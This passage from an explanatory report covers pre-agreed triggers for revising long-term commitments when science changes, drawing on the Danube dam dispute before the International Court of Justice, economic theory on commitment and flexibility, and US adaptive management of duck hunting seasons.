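# Pre-agreed triggers for revising long-term commitments when the science changes

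## What a reopening clause is and what happens without one

A reopening clause, or reopener, is a term in an agreement that allows or requires the parties to revise stated parts of it if a condition they set in advance is met. Drafters use these clauses in agreements that must last for decades while knowledge about their subject keeps changing, such as river treaties, pollution settlements and operating licences for dams. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has a similar procedure. So does adaptive management, in which resource managers use monitoring results to update both their models and their next decision. AI developers face a similar drafting problem in their AI safety frameworks, the published policies that link dangerous capabilities of their models to the safeguards they will apply.

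The need for a reopening clause is easiest to see in a long agreement that lacked one, such as the 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Their successors were still arguing about the water in August 2026.

### The Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dispute

The 1977 treaty covered about 200 kilometres of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. As the International Court of Justice described it in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), each state would pay half the cost, own half of the main works and take half the electricity. At Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, a bypass canal would feed a 720-megawatt power plant. The planners meant to run the plant in bursts at hours of peak demand, and a second dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the surges. The treaty had no provision on termination. It had three environmental articles,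 on water quality, nature and fishing, but left the means of protecting water and nature to a technical document, the Joint Contractual Plan, which the two sides often amended.

By 1989 the project had drawn intense criticism in Hungary. The plan left as little as 50 cubic metres of water per second in the old riverbed, or 200 in the growing season if needed, not counting the water sent to the side-arms. Hungary argued that at such flows the Danube would drain the groundwater of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian floodplain, instead of feeding it. It also feared that erosion below Nagymaros would ruin wells that supplied two thirds of Budapest's water. The government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, abandoned it in October, and in May 1992 gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. Czechoslovakia had meanwhile started building Variant C, a substitute dam on its own territory,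 and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal.

Slovakia inherited the dispute in 1993 and, jointly with Hungary, took it to the International Court of Justice. *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court's press release on the day of the judgment, reports that the judges found that Hungary had no right to abandon its works, that Czechoslovakia had no right to put Variant C into operation, that Hungary and Slovakia owed each other compensation, and that the treaty was still in force.

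Hungary also used its new environmental knowledge to argue that necessity excused the 1989 stoppage. Necessity is a defence for a state that breaks an obligation because nothing else will protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but it found that the dangers were long-term and uncertain, and that uncertainty alone, however serious, could not establish a peril. A distant danger could count as imminent only if the evidence at the time showed it to be certain and inevitable.

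That standard is very hard for an ecological forecast to meet. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences wrote in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was completed. The evidence that might have justified stopping the works would therefore have arrived years after they were finished. Even a successful plea would have excused Hungary only for as long as the necessity lasted, and would not have ended the treaty.

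The judges held that the treaty "is not static" and did not require the two states to return to the 1977 plans. Its environmental articles imposed a continuing duty, so the states had to apply current standards to old activities as well as new ones. They were to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo plant and negotiate a satisfactory volume of water for the old riverbed and the side-arms, which the Court did not specify. Because both states had given up peak operation, the Court no longer saw any point in building Nagymaros.

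The agreement that brought Hungary and Slovakia's case to the International Court of Justice let either state ask for an additional judgment if six months of talks on carrying out the first one failed. Slovakia asked in September 1998, blaming Hungary's unwillingness to comply. Talks resumed, and the request stayed pending for almost nineteen years until Slovakia withdrew it. The Court noted in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017) that both states kept their right to come back. Builders finished only a modified version of the Slovak part of the dam system, according to *Kolos na Dunaji* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

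During the drought of August 2026, Hungary, whose Paks nuclear plant was in difficulty, asked for more water from Gabčíkovo. ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026) reported that the Slovak environment minister refused and described the existing 400 cubic metres per second as Slovakia's international obligation. According to Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary*, Hungary's foreign minister said that Slovakia had promised to keep up that flow and to give Hungary priority for extra water if rain reached Slovakia first. The figure comes from a temporary agreement of April 1995, which set it as the annual average for the old bed and was due to lapse 14 days after the judgment.

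### The general rule on changed circumstances

When it terminated the treaty Hungary also relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 convention on how states make, apply and end treaties. Article 62 is the general rule for agreements that events have overtaken. The Convention did not apply directly to the 1977 treaty, but the International Court of Justice regards this article as, in many respects, a statement of customary law, which binds states anyway. A party that invokes it has to show all of the following:

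- The circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty have changed fundamentally.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
- Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

A party cannot use the rule in Article 62 against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or if its own breach caused the change. A party that succeeds can terminate, withdraw from or suspend the treaty, but Article 62 gives it no right to better terms. In *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, the Energy Charter, the organisation behind a treaty on energy investment, describes the rule as well established and open to use only in exceptional circumstances.

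Hungary cited political upheaval, the project's falling profitability, the progress of environmental knowledge and new environmental law. The Court rejected these grounds, both individually and together. It reasoned that new developments in environmental knowledge had not been "completely unforeseen", and that the three environmental articles were designed to accommodate change.

Those articles were too general to oblige Czechoslovakia to do anything specific until the two sides had negotiated the details. Yet they showed that both parties had expected knowledge to change, which defeated Hungary's plea that nobody had foreseen it. A vague promise to take the environment into account can therefore leave a party in a weaker position than it appears to be.

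Hungary probably would not have done much better under a treaty that never mentioned the environment, because the last condition on the list requires a radical transformation of the obligations. New science changes what a party expects to happen if it performs, but it usually doesn't change what the party has to do. The dam that Hungary still owed in 1992 was much the same as in 1977. Slovakia argued along these lines, and the judges agreed that nothing had radically transformed the obligations. A party may also not get a ruling on the science at all. Both states filed what the judges called an "impressive amount of scientific material", but the judges found that they could answer the legal questions without deciding whose science was better.

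The strictness is justified, because if a new study could end a treaty, a party that regretted its bargain would only need to commission one. Hungary's conduct did not help its case. In February 1989 it signed a protocol to speed up the works, and three months later it stopped them, in a year when, by its own account, scientific knowledge had advanced significantly. The Court acknowledged that Hungary was then going through profound changes, which may have made it hard to co-ordinate different views. Given this strictness, a party that wants new evidence to count has to get a procedure for considering it written into the agreement at the start.

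### The working parts of a reopening clause

In this report, a commitment is an obligation that a party cannot drop or change at will during an agreed period. A reopening clause keeps the commitment in force but sets out how part of it may be changed. Such a clause has six parts, and the 1977 treaty is a useful example because it lacks many of them.

| Part | What the drafters have to settle | The 1977 treaty, on environmental harm |
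|---|---|---|
| Locked commitment | Which obligations hold, and for how long | Build and jointly run the whole system; no provision for ending it |
| Trigger | The condition, written in advance, whose occurrence requires a stated action | None; only general duties to protect water, nature and fishing |
| Judge of the evidence | Who decides whether the condition has occurred | Delegates of the two governments, then the governments themselves |
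| Response | What must happen next, such as talks, a pause or a different number | None; changes to the Joint Contractual Plan needed agreement |
| Limits on reopening | Which terms stay closed, how often the clause can operate, which way terms can move | None |
| Default outcome | The rule that applies if a review or renegotiation ends without agreement | None |

The gap shown by the empty last row probably did the most damage. Disputes could go no higher than the two governments, which were the parties that disagreed. Each state then acted alone on its own territory: Hungary stopped building, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The treaty also had no rule on whether construction should continue while experts studied the question. Hungary wanted construction to stop before any joint study, Czechoslovakia wanted the study without a stop, and the International Court of Justice could not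 attribute the failure to agree to one side alone. The 1993 agreement that sent the case to the Court handled deadlock better by setting six months for talks, after which either side could return to the Court.

A one-way clause, or ratchet, is a revision rule that makes it easier to tighten a commitment than to loosen it. On the Danube, a ratchet might have let a panel of experts raise the minimum flow in the old riverbed but required both governments to consent to any cut.

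Three other devices serve a similar purpose, and the Danube agreements contain something close to each. One is an automatic adjustment, a response fixed in the agreement that takes effect without new negotiation once the trigger is met. Under Article 14 of the 1977 treaty, if a state drew more water than planned and power output fell as a result, its share of the electricity shrank correspondingly. The judges cited this article when they explained that Hungary could have taken more water for the floodplain and accepted a smaller share of the electricity, instead of abandoning the works.

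A scheduled review is a re-examination on a fixed date, whatever the evidence then shows. The Joint Contractual Plan came near to this with its preliminary operating rules, which were to give way to final ones within a year of start-up. An expiry clause, or sunset, ends a commitment on a set date unless the parties renew it; the 14-day limit in the 1995 agreement worked in roughly this way, though it ran from an event with no known date. (Investment lawyers use "sunset clause" for nearly the opposite, a term that keeps protections alive after a state has left a treaty.)

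A review or expiry clause takes effect on a set date, even if relevant evidence turns up earlier, whereas a reopener takes effect whenever the evidence arrives. Unlike an automatic adjustment, a reopener usually leaves the parties to agree new terms, so it depends heavily on the default outcome if they fail to agree.

### Triggers on conditions and triggers on understanding

Suppose the 1977 treaty had required the operator to open the sluices if the flow at a certain gauge in the old bed dropped below 50 cubic metres per second. That would be a trigger on conditions. Such a trigger depends on a measured state of the world and assumes an accepted understanding of how the system works, in this case that 50 cubic metres per second is enough.

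Suppose the gauge never reads below 50, but the groundwater under the Szigetköz sinks anyway because 50 was too low from the start. The parties would be complying with the treaty while the floodplain dried out. To require a revision in this case, the treaty would have needed a trigger on understanding, which is met when evidence shows that the accepted understanding is wrong or incomplete. It might read, "If monitoring shows that the agreed flow does not sustain the groundwater, the parties must set a new flow."

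The line between a condition and evidence is not perfectly sharp, because a groundwater reading can be either. A low water table in a drought is a condition, but if the water table is low in an ordinary year, with the agreed flow running in full, that is evidence against the assumption behind the agreed flow.

The International Court of Justice recorded that Czechoslovakia and later Slovakia each offered something like a trigger based on scientific understanding during the dispute. In January 1992 Czechoslovakia said it would stop work on Variant C if a three-sided committee of experts and a test run of Gabčíkovo were to "confirm that negative ecological effects exceed its benefits". This offer specified who would judge, what evidence they would use and what would happen as a result, which is more than the treaty did. But it gave no method for weighing lost floodplain against electricity,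 and Hungary would not accept construction continuing in the meantime. Slovakia later told the Court that it would give up peak operation at the plant once there was clear proof of environmental harm, if that proof was "accepted by both Parties". Under that wording, the state that gains from peak operation can block the trigger by refusing to accept the proof.

These defects are hard to fix through better drafting. When a trigger depends on conditions, the drafters know what to measure, which instrument to use and what threshold to set, and anyone can check the measurement. When it depends on scientific understanding, they have to describe evidence against their own best model without knowing where the model will fail. That evidence tends to build up slowly from studies with conflicting results, so somebody has to judge it, and the parties have to trust whoever does so before they know whom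 the decision will hurt. A party that regrets the agreement could use loose wording to reopen it on the strength of one convenient study, but strict wording may require the sort of certainty that ecologists could not provide in 1989.

The response is also harder to write. When a gauge reads low, the remedy is more water, and the drafters can work out in advance how much. If the model behind the agreed number turns out to be wrong, nobody yet knows the right number. The agreement can specify little more in advance than who will look for it, how long they have, and how the river will be managed in the meantime.

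## Why parties bind themselves and what a right to reopen costs

An agreement needs a trigger only if the parties can't reopen it whenever a new study appears. Drafters restrict reopening because people who expect the terms to change later behave differently now. Economists study this effect as time inconsistency and hold-up. The case for staying flexible rests on quasi-option value, which is the benefit of delaying an irreversible step while evidence is still coming in.

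### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses stand there, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build unless a law forbids it, and the government pays for the dams and levees. If the government could bind itself never to provide that protection, the plain would stay empty and the protection would be unnecessary.

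Nobody in this story is ignorant or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume a fixed, agreed goal and policymakers who know the effects of their actions. In their two-period version, people make choices x₁ and x₂, the government sets a later policy π₂, and S measures social welfare. A government that picks the best π₂ once x₁ is in the past leaves out the term

(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)],

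which is the effect that the expected policy had on people's earlier choices. Its choice is optimal only if that term is zero.

Their remedy is to adopt simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and to make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that Congress legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years.

They also found a danger in constant updating. They simulated a government that sets a tax credit using an estimated model of how firms invest, re-estimates the model after firms respond, and then resets the credit. The policy usually settled down, but it performed worse than other simple rules they found. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was doing worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings grew with every round. Each new estimate treated firms'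 behaviour as independent of the government's rule, even though firms were responding to it.

This danger comes from the parties and not from the river, because the groundwater under the Szigetköz does not respond to expectations about a treaty. Kydland and Prescott handle uncertainty by letting a rule depend on what people can observe, and a trigger tied to conditions is a rule of that kind. For a government that lacks a tested theory of the economy, they recommend steady policies such as constant tax rates. That advice is poorly suited to a river, where a constant flow set at the wrong level keeps doing damage.

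### Hold-up

Hold-up can occur when, before the terms are final, one party must spend money it cannot recover. Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, describes a seller who invests in a good for a particular buyer. Both can see the investment and what it is worth, but they cannot prove either to a court, so they cannot write a contract that depends on them. They bargain over the price after the seller has spent the money. A seller who expects to keep only half of the return will invest too little, or not at all.

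Suppose an investor can build an asset that costs 40 and creates 60 of value. If the other party can always reopen the split and they then share the 60 equally, the investor gets 30 and does not build. If instead the investor keeps the full 60 unless a trigger reopens the split, and the trigger has a 20 per cent chance of occurring, the expected return is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54, so the investor builds. The other party can take its share as a fixed payment at signing, which leaves the incentive to build unchanged. With these numbers, the investor builds as long as the chance of reopening is below two thirds.

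However, the investor has to believe that the chance of reopening is 20 per cent. Reopening moves 30 to the other party, so that party would gain from spending up to 30 on studies and lawyers to set off the trigger. Such spending has very little effect on a trigger based on conditions, but it may have a large effect on one based on understanding, where a sensible investor will assume a chance well above 20 per cent. Limits on what can be reopened give more reliable protection. If reopening can shift at most 10 of the 60, the investor gets at least 50 and builds even when reopening is certain.

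Parties cannot easily rule out renegotiation, even if they would prefer to. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that two parties can always rescind their contract and negotiate a new one, which severely limits the revision mechanisms they can write into it. For instance, a clause that punishes both sides for failing to agree has little force if both would rather waive it.

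Other economists have tried to design the renegotiation in advance. Schmitz reports that Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey showed in 1994 that this can lead both sides to invest efficiently, provided the original contract also sets the right default level of trade. One such design gives one party the right to make a final offer. Schmitz objects that a final offer works only if a refusal ends the talks, even though both parties would still gain by continuing them.

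The default outcome matters in this theory even if it never takes effect, because each side bargains from what it would get without a deal. In an example Schmitz takes from Edlin and Reichelstein, a seller underinvests if the default is no trade and overinvests if it is full trade at a fixed price. An intermediate default gives the right incentive. This works when the investment lowers the investor's own costs. If the benefit goes to the other side and the parties divide the gains by ordinary bargaining, even an elaborate contract cannot secure efficient investment. A state that builds sewage works so that its downstream neighbour gets cleaner water is roughly in that position.

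These results assume that each party knows what the deal is worth to both of them. If each knows only what it is worth to itself, Schmitz notes, no voluntary bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through. The parties can do better if they agree on the procedure before either learns what the deal is worth to it. This is probably the best theoretical argument for agreeing on a reopening clause at the start, because neither side knows whom the evidence will favour before it arrives.

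### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher worked out the case for delay in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. For example, a dam might yield 100 if environmental harm is low and −150 if it is high, with a 40 per cent chance of high harm. If the dam is built after waiting for evidence, its value is 10 lower.

| Choice | Low harm (60%) | High harm (40%) | Expected value |
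|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −150 | 0 |
| Wait, then build only if harm is low | 90 | 0 | 54 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If θ is the unknown level of harm, B(1, θ) the value of a dam built later and B(0, θ) the value of having none, the quasi-option value is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

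The first term is the expected payoff from learning θ and then choosing, which here is 54. The second is the best expected payoff from choosing without learning θ. Building a late dam without that information would be worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 160 = −10, so the better choice is no dam, worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 54. It can never be negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

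The example favors waiting because it assumes the evidence settles the question completely. If the study gives the right answer only four times in five, waiting is worth about 30. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also found that some of the results change if the developer can build part of a project instead of all or nothing.

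The OECD explains that the argument for delay depends on the parties being able to learn while they wait, as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility. On the Danube it was doubtful that they could, because the Hungarian Academy thought monitoring had to come after construction. When the parties can learn only by operating a project, delay has a cost and teaches them little.

A reopening clause can provide some of the benefit of waiting. Suppose the parties build the dam now, but a clause lets them change how they run it if harm turns out to be high, which cuts the loss from 150 to 50. Building now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, instead of 0. Waiting would still be better if it settled the question, unless the clause could cut the loss to less than 15. A clause is therefore a good substitute for delay only when the parties can undo most of the harm.

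Both this argument and the hold-up problem depend on sunk costs. An investor who cannot get the money back has reason to wait for evidence before building and to insist on firm terms before spending anything.

### How much discretion to allow

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how much freedom to leave a person who will learn something useful later but will also face temptation. In their example, a saver plans in advance how to divide her consumption between c today and k later. She values this at θU(c) + W(k), where θ is the urgency of today's needs. When she chooses, however, she acts on θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, and so gives the future too little weight. Only she observes θ. She can rule out some of her future choices in advance, but she cannot buy insurance against a high θ.

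The best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving, and under a condition on the spread of θ the saver needs no other rule. Amador and colleagues explain that in the most urgent cases, a saver left free would spend more than her earlier self would approve for any level of need, so freedom in that range has no value. In their simplest version, with only two levels of need, the saver should have less freedom the stronger her temptation is relative to the real variation in her needs. The equivalent rule for a river is a minimum flow that the operator may exceed at will but may not reduce.

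If an outsider could verify θ, the conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear, because the contract could depend on θ directly. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, study the case where verification is possible but expensive. World trade rules let a government set any tariff up to a negotiated cap, but to exceed the cap it must show that circumstances justify doing so. Verification is therefore needed only when a government wants to exceed the cap.

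A party can also pay for flexibility directly. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrects two of Amador and colleagues' results and shows that the best arrangement may force the saver to waste some resources when in greatest need. Similarly, in Rosendorff and Milner's 2001 model of escape clauses in trade agreements, a country under domestic pressure may break the rules for a while if it bears a cost, which discourages it from using the clause when the pressure is slight. Boockmann and Thurner's *Flexibility provisions in multilateral environmental treaties* (2006) describes the purpose of flexibility as surviving a temporary shock while keeping up long-run cooperation.

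Unlike an import surge, new scientific understanding is not temporary. A country can return to its old tariff once a surge has passed, but parties who discover that the agreed flow was always too low have no adequate flow to return to. Halac and Yared adapted the savings model to allow for persistent shocks and applied it to government borrowing, but in their version the government still knows the shock and keeps it private. Scientific evidence is often available to both parties, who interpret it differently. Making reopening more burdensome shows how strongly a party wants to reopen, but that party may still be wrong about the science.

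Barbara Koremenos's learning model, also from 2001, comes closer. As Boockmann and Thurner summarise it, flexibility reduces the risk that an agreement will have unexpected results. The parties make the agreement renegotiable and adjust it once they see how it works in practice, so what they learn can have a lasting effect on the terms. This suits a treaty with reasonably quick and clear results better than one on slow ecological damage, where the first renegotiation may come before there is much to see.

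### Models and data for environmental treaties

Boockmann and Thurner extended the hold-up problem to treaties with many members. In their model, N identical countries must all take part for any of them to benefit, and no court awards damages. Each country first sinks money into preparing to comply. A shock then hits one of them, and the countries carry out the treaty, renegotiate who pays what, or let it fail.

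If the countries cannot renegotiate, the one hit by the shock leaves too readily, because it ignores what the others lose. Free renegotiation avoids that waste, but the countries invest even less, since each keeps only 1/N of the return on its own investment (a tenth in a group of ten). When renegotiation has a moderate cost, raising that cost always increases investment in groups of more than five. In smaller groups it may reduce investment, in which case making renegotiation cheaper benefits everyone. A two-country river treaty may therefore need less protection against reopening than a global convention.

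Treaties on tanker pollution show what the investment can involve. A 1954 convention limited the oil that tankers could discharge, which did not necessarily require new equipment. Its 1973 successor, MARPOL, made shipowners fit new tankers with separate ballast tanks, a cost they cannot recover if other states abandon the convention.

Boockmann and Thurner also coded the amendment rules of 400 texts adopted after the Second World War, of which 102 were main treaties and the rest protocols, annexes and appendices. None had a fixed end, and only about 11 per cent named a date for possible revision. About 39 per cent of the main treaties did not specify how to adopt an amendment, which leaves them with the Vienna Convention's default of unanimous consent. Of the appendices to annexes, which are the most technical texts, 71 per cent let an amendment take effect unless enough states object, compared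 with 3 per cent of main treaties. These figures don't show how often states used the rules.

Treaties from the 1990s had stricter amendment rules than those from the 1970s. Boockmann and Thurner think this fits their theory, because later treaties required more real investment. Their direct check is slight, covering only the three treaties with the strictest combination of rules. Two of these required states to set up systems for monitoring or cleaning up pollution, but the third, on Antarctic wildlife, had no obvious sunk costs. Boockmann and Thurner left a proper statistical test to later research. The looser rules for appendices have at least two possible explanations, because technical details change faster and may also have less money depending on them.

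The model applies only partly to changing science. It assumes a shock that hits a single country, and renegotiation only redistributes the costs of a fixed goal. Evidence that a treaty is based on a wrong scientific model can affect every member at once and may change the goal itself.

### Surprises that nobody can list

In most of these models, the parties know what might happen and usually how likely each outcome is. The dam's builders, for example, know that there is a 40 per cent chance of high harm. If nobody had thought of the harm, they would in effect put its chance at zero, value the dam at 100 if built now and 90 if built later, and build at once. The calculation therefore assigns no value to flexibility in the cases where the parties turn out to need it most.

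Theorists disagree about how much this matters. Schmitz reports that Maskin and Tirole proved in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future events can often do as well as parties who can, as long as they foresee the possible payoffs. They agree in advance on a procedure for reporting what has happened and fill in the descriptions later. Hart and Moore, and separately Segal, replied that such procedures can be worthless if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation. Schmitz finds it hard to make sense of parties who cannot describe an event but know exactly what it would be worth to them. That criticism seems right for environmental agreements, where an unexpected harm usually comes with an unexpected cost.

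Parties can still prepare for surprises they cannot specify in advance. Besides choosing an examiner and a deadline, they can cap how much a revision may change the terms. In the asset example, the limit of 10 protects the investor whatever the surprise is, but it also prevents a larger correction if the science justifies one.

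## Adaptive management and its pre-set triggers

Nobody can list every surprise in advance, but experts can usually list the explanations they are already arguing about. Adaptive management starts from that list. Most accounts trace the method to *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), which the ecologist C. S. Holling edited, and to Carl Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Agencies usually predicted a project's effects once, chose measures to limit the harm, and went ahead. Holling and Walters wanted managers to treat the prediction as a hypothesis and keep testing it, in a loop:

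1. Managers set objectives that they can measure.
2. They write down competing models of how the system works.
3. They choose the action that does best, given how far they believe each model.
4. They monitor the result.
5. They compare it with each model's prediction and shift their belief towards the models that predicted well.
6. They choose the next action using the updated beliefs, and the loop starts again.

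Adaptive management requires more than changing course when something goes wrong. Schultz and Nie (2012) point out in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* that trial and error tests no hypothesis, so managers can keep adjusting without ever finding the cause of the problem.

In active adaptive management, managers choose some actions partly to learn from the results, and they use controls and replication as in an experiment. In the more common passive form, they do what currently looks best and learn from monitoring. Passive learning is cheaper, but it often leaves the cause of a change uncertain.

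### How the United States sets its duck seasons

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to regulate duck hunting since 1995. Survey crews estimate the number of breeding mallards and prairie ponds each spring. In the Mississippi and Central Flyways, two of the four migration corridors used as hunting regions, these estimates determine whether the season is closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal. According to the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), a restrictive season in the Mississippi Flyway means 30 days and three ducks a day, and a liberal one means 60 days and six ducks a day. Hunters are expected to kill 5.5 per cent of adult male mallards in a restrictive season and 11.1 per cent in a liberal one.

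Biologists disagreed about how such a harvest affects the population. If hunting deaths are additive, they come on top of natural deaths. If they are compensatory, fewer ducks die of other causes, and moderate hunting reduces the population only slightly. Biologists also disagreed about how sharply reproduction falls when ducks are crowded. Two answers to each question gave four models, and the Service started each at a weight of 25 per cent.

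Bayes' rule turns each new count into new weights. If wᵢ is the weight on model i, and Lᵢ is the likelihood of the observed count under that model, the new weight is

wᵢ′ = wᵢLᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ.

Suppose there are only two models, each with a weight of 50 per cent. The additive model predicts 7.4 million mallards next spring and the compensatory model 8.2 million, both with a standard error of 0.5 million. The survey count is 7.6 million. With normally distributed errors, the likelihoods are proportional to exp(−0.4²/2) = 0.92 and exp(−1.2²/2) = 0.49. The additive model's new weight is 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.49), or 65 per cent. One year's count is weak evidence, however, and the next can reverse the change. If the models predict 7.0 and 7.8 million the following year and the count is 7.7 million, the additive model's weight falls to 42 per cent.

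The weights then enter the choice of season. In simplified form, the Service looks for the season a that achieves

V(x) = maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ[H(a, x) + V(x′)],

where x is the present number of mallards and ponds, H is this year's harvest and V(x′) is the value of future harvests from next year's population. Suppose a liberal season kills 500,000 more mallards than a restrictive one. If the additive model is right, all of them are missing next spring, and if the compensatory model is right, none are. At equal weights the expected loss is 250,000 birds. At 72 per cent on the additive model it is 360,000, which makes a restrictive season more attractive at the same count.

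The Service solves this problem for every combination of mallard and pond numbers and publishes the answers as a table. Each cell is a trigger that pairs conditions with a response chosen in advance. Because the models are weighted, the table also changes as evidence builds up for one of them, a feature the 1977 Danube treaty lacked. Revision can therefore start without anyone first proving that the old understanding was wrong.

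### What the weights did and did not settle

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2006) put 91 per cent of the weight on weakly density-dependent reproduction and 58 per cent on additive mortality, in which hunting deaths add to natural deaths. In the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021), these weights had risen to more than 99 per cent and 72 per cent. The question about reproduction was nearly settled. The effect of hunting matters most to a hunting regulator, but 24 years of counts had moved the odds of additive mortality only from even to about 2.6 to 1.

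One likely reason is that the regulations hardly varied. Scott Boomer, who coordinates the programme's working group, said on the Ducks Unlimited Podcast that seasons had been liberal throughout its first 25 years. The Service still had no experience of the current moderate or restrictive seasons when it prepared the 2025 rules. It is hard to learn how hunting affects a population when the amount of hunting changes little. An active programme would have tried a restrictive season in some years to learn its effect, even though hunters would have had less opportunity to hunt.

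Before the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service allowed hunting seasons to open earlier and close later in 2002, it expected the extra time to raise the mallard harvest rate by about 15 per cent. It later estimated the increase at about 4 per cent, but warned that a reliable answer would need controls and random assignment.

The loop also depends on the survey, because its counts test the models. The pandemic stopped most of the counting in 2020 and 2021, so the Service froze the weights and used a predicted population of 8.62 million, in place of a count, to set the 2022 season.

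A deeper limitation is that Bayes' rule can only rank the models on the list. Suppose that, in the example with weights of 65 and 35 per cent and predictions of 7.0 and 7.8 million, the survey finds 9.5 million. Both predictions are far too low, but the compensatory model's weight rises to more than 99 per cent because its error is smaller. Something similar happened in 1999. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the weights had changed little until all four models under-predicted that year's increase, perhaps because they all lacked some important factor. A trigger on understanding that only compares the listed models will therefore miss the case in which all of them are wrong, unless someone also checks how large the errors are.

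### Double-loop learning

Replacing the list is a job for what the Service calls double-loop learning. In the first loop, managers update their beliefs within a fixed framework. In the second, they ask whether the models, the available actions and the objectives are still the right ones. The Service has done this several times:

- In 2002 it revised the mallard models extensively, correcting an 11 per cent upward bias in estimated population growth, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002).
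- In 2003, at the request of the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, it ruled out closed seasons whenever the mallard population was at least 5.5 million.
- In 2008 it took Alaskan birds out of the mid-continent population and had to rescale that limit. Simple subtraction gave 5.25 million, but simulations then showed 70 per cent more closed seasons, so the Service chose 4.75 million, which kept the strategy's expected performance the same.
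- In 2022 it replaced the four weighted models with one integrated model, which treats the effect of hunting and the strength of crowding as uncertain quantities and re-estimates them every year.

The objective also changed. For the 2022 season, the Service still reduced the value it placed on harvest if it expected the population to fall below a goal of 8.5 million. By the 2025 season it no longer did so, and maximised long-term harvest subject to the limit on closed seasons. The two published tables, which both assume that the previous season was liberal, show how much the changes mattered.

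| Mallards counted | 2022 season rule | 2025 season rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | Closed | Closed to liberal, depending on ponds |
| 5.5 million | Restrictive | Restrictive to liberal, depending on ponds |
| 6.25 million | Restrictive | Liberal |
| 7.5 million | Restrictive or liberal, depending on ponds | Liberal |
| 8.5 million | Liberal | Liberal |

The survey found 6.22 million mallards in 2023. At that count, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* gives a liberal season as the best choice, while the table for 2022 would have given the Mississippi Flyway half as many days and half the daily limit.

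Dropping the population goal cannot explain all of this. On its own, a looser rule should leave fewer ducks, but the Service expected an average of 7.79 million mallards under the 2025 rule, up from 7.14 million under the 2022 rule. Mallards must therefore withstand hunting better in the new model than in the old one.

The limit for northern pintails, another duck species, changed in a similar way. The Service counted 2.22 million pintails in 2023 and set a limit of one bird a day. In 2024 it counted only 1.97 million, but it had adopted a new model by then, and the limit rose to three. The new table would have allowed three birds at the 2023 count too. In both cases better models may well have justified the looser limits. But a party that had agreed to the old table, expecting only the weights to change, would have found that the second loop mattered much more than the first.

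The timing of the second loop is also less firm. The Atlantic Flyway, which now bases its general duck season on four other kinds of duck, had planned a double-loop review after its fifth regulatory cycle but postponed it by two years to collect enough data, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2022*. The Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) lists a session at the group's 2023 meeting called "An emerging crisis for AHM", led by Boomer and Fred Johnson. Members of the group worried that the pandemic and budget problems had made the programme less able to adapt to large environmental changes.

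### Triggers in US federal plans

Few agencies have a continental survey and a set of competing models, and most rely on simpler if-then commitments. To study how US agencies used such triggers, Schultz and Nie examined the agencies' plans and the law and politics around them. *Decision Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011) covered eight cases, their 2012 law article covered six, and a shorter 2012 article, *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, covered three. These case studies can show how a trigger fails, but not how often triggers fail.

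The following examples come from the law article.

| Plan | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plum Creek, a timber company's habitat plan | Streams warm by 1 °C with logging | Revise or add streamside protections |
| Columbia River dams | "Significant decline" in wild salmon | Rapid action on dams, predators, fishing and hatcheries |
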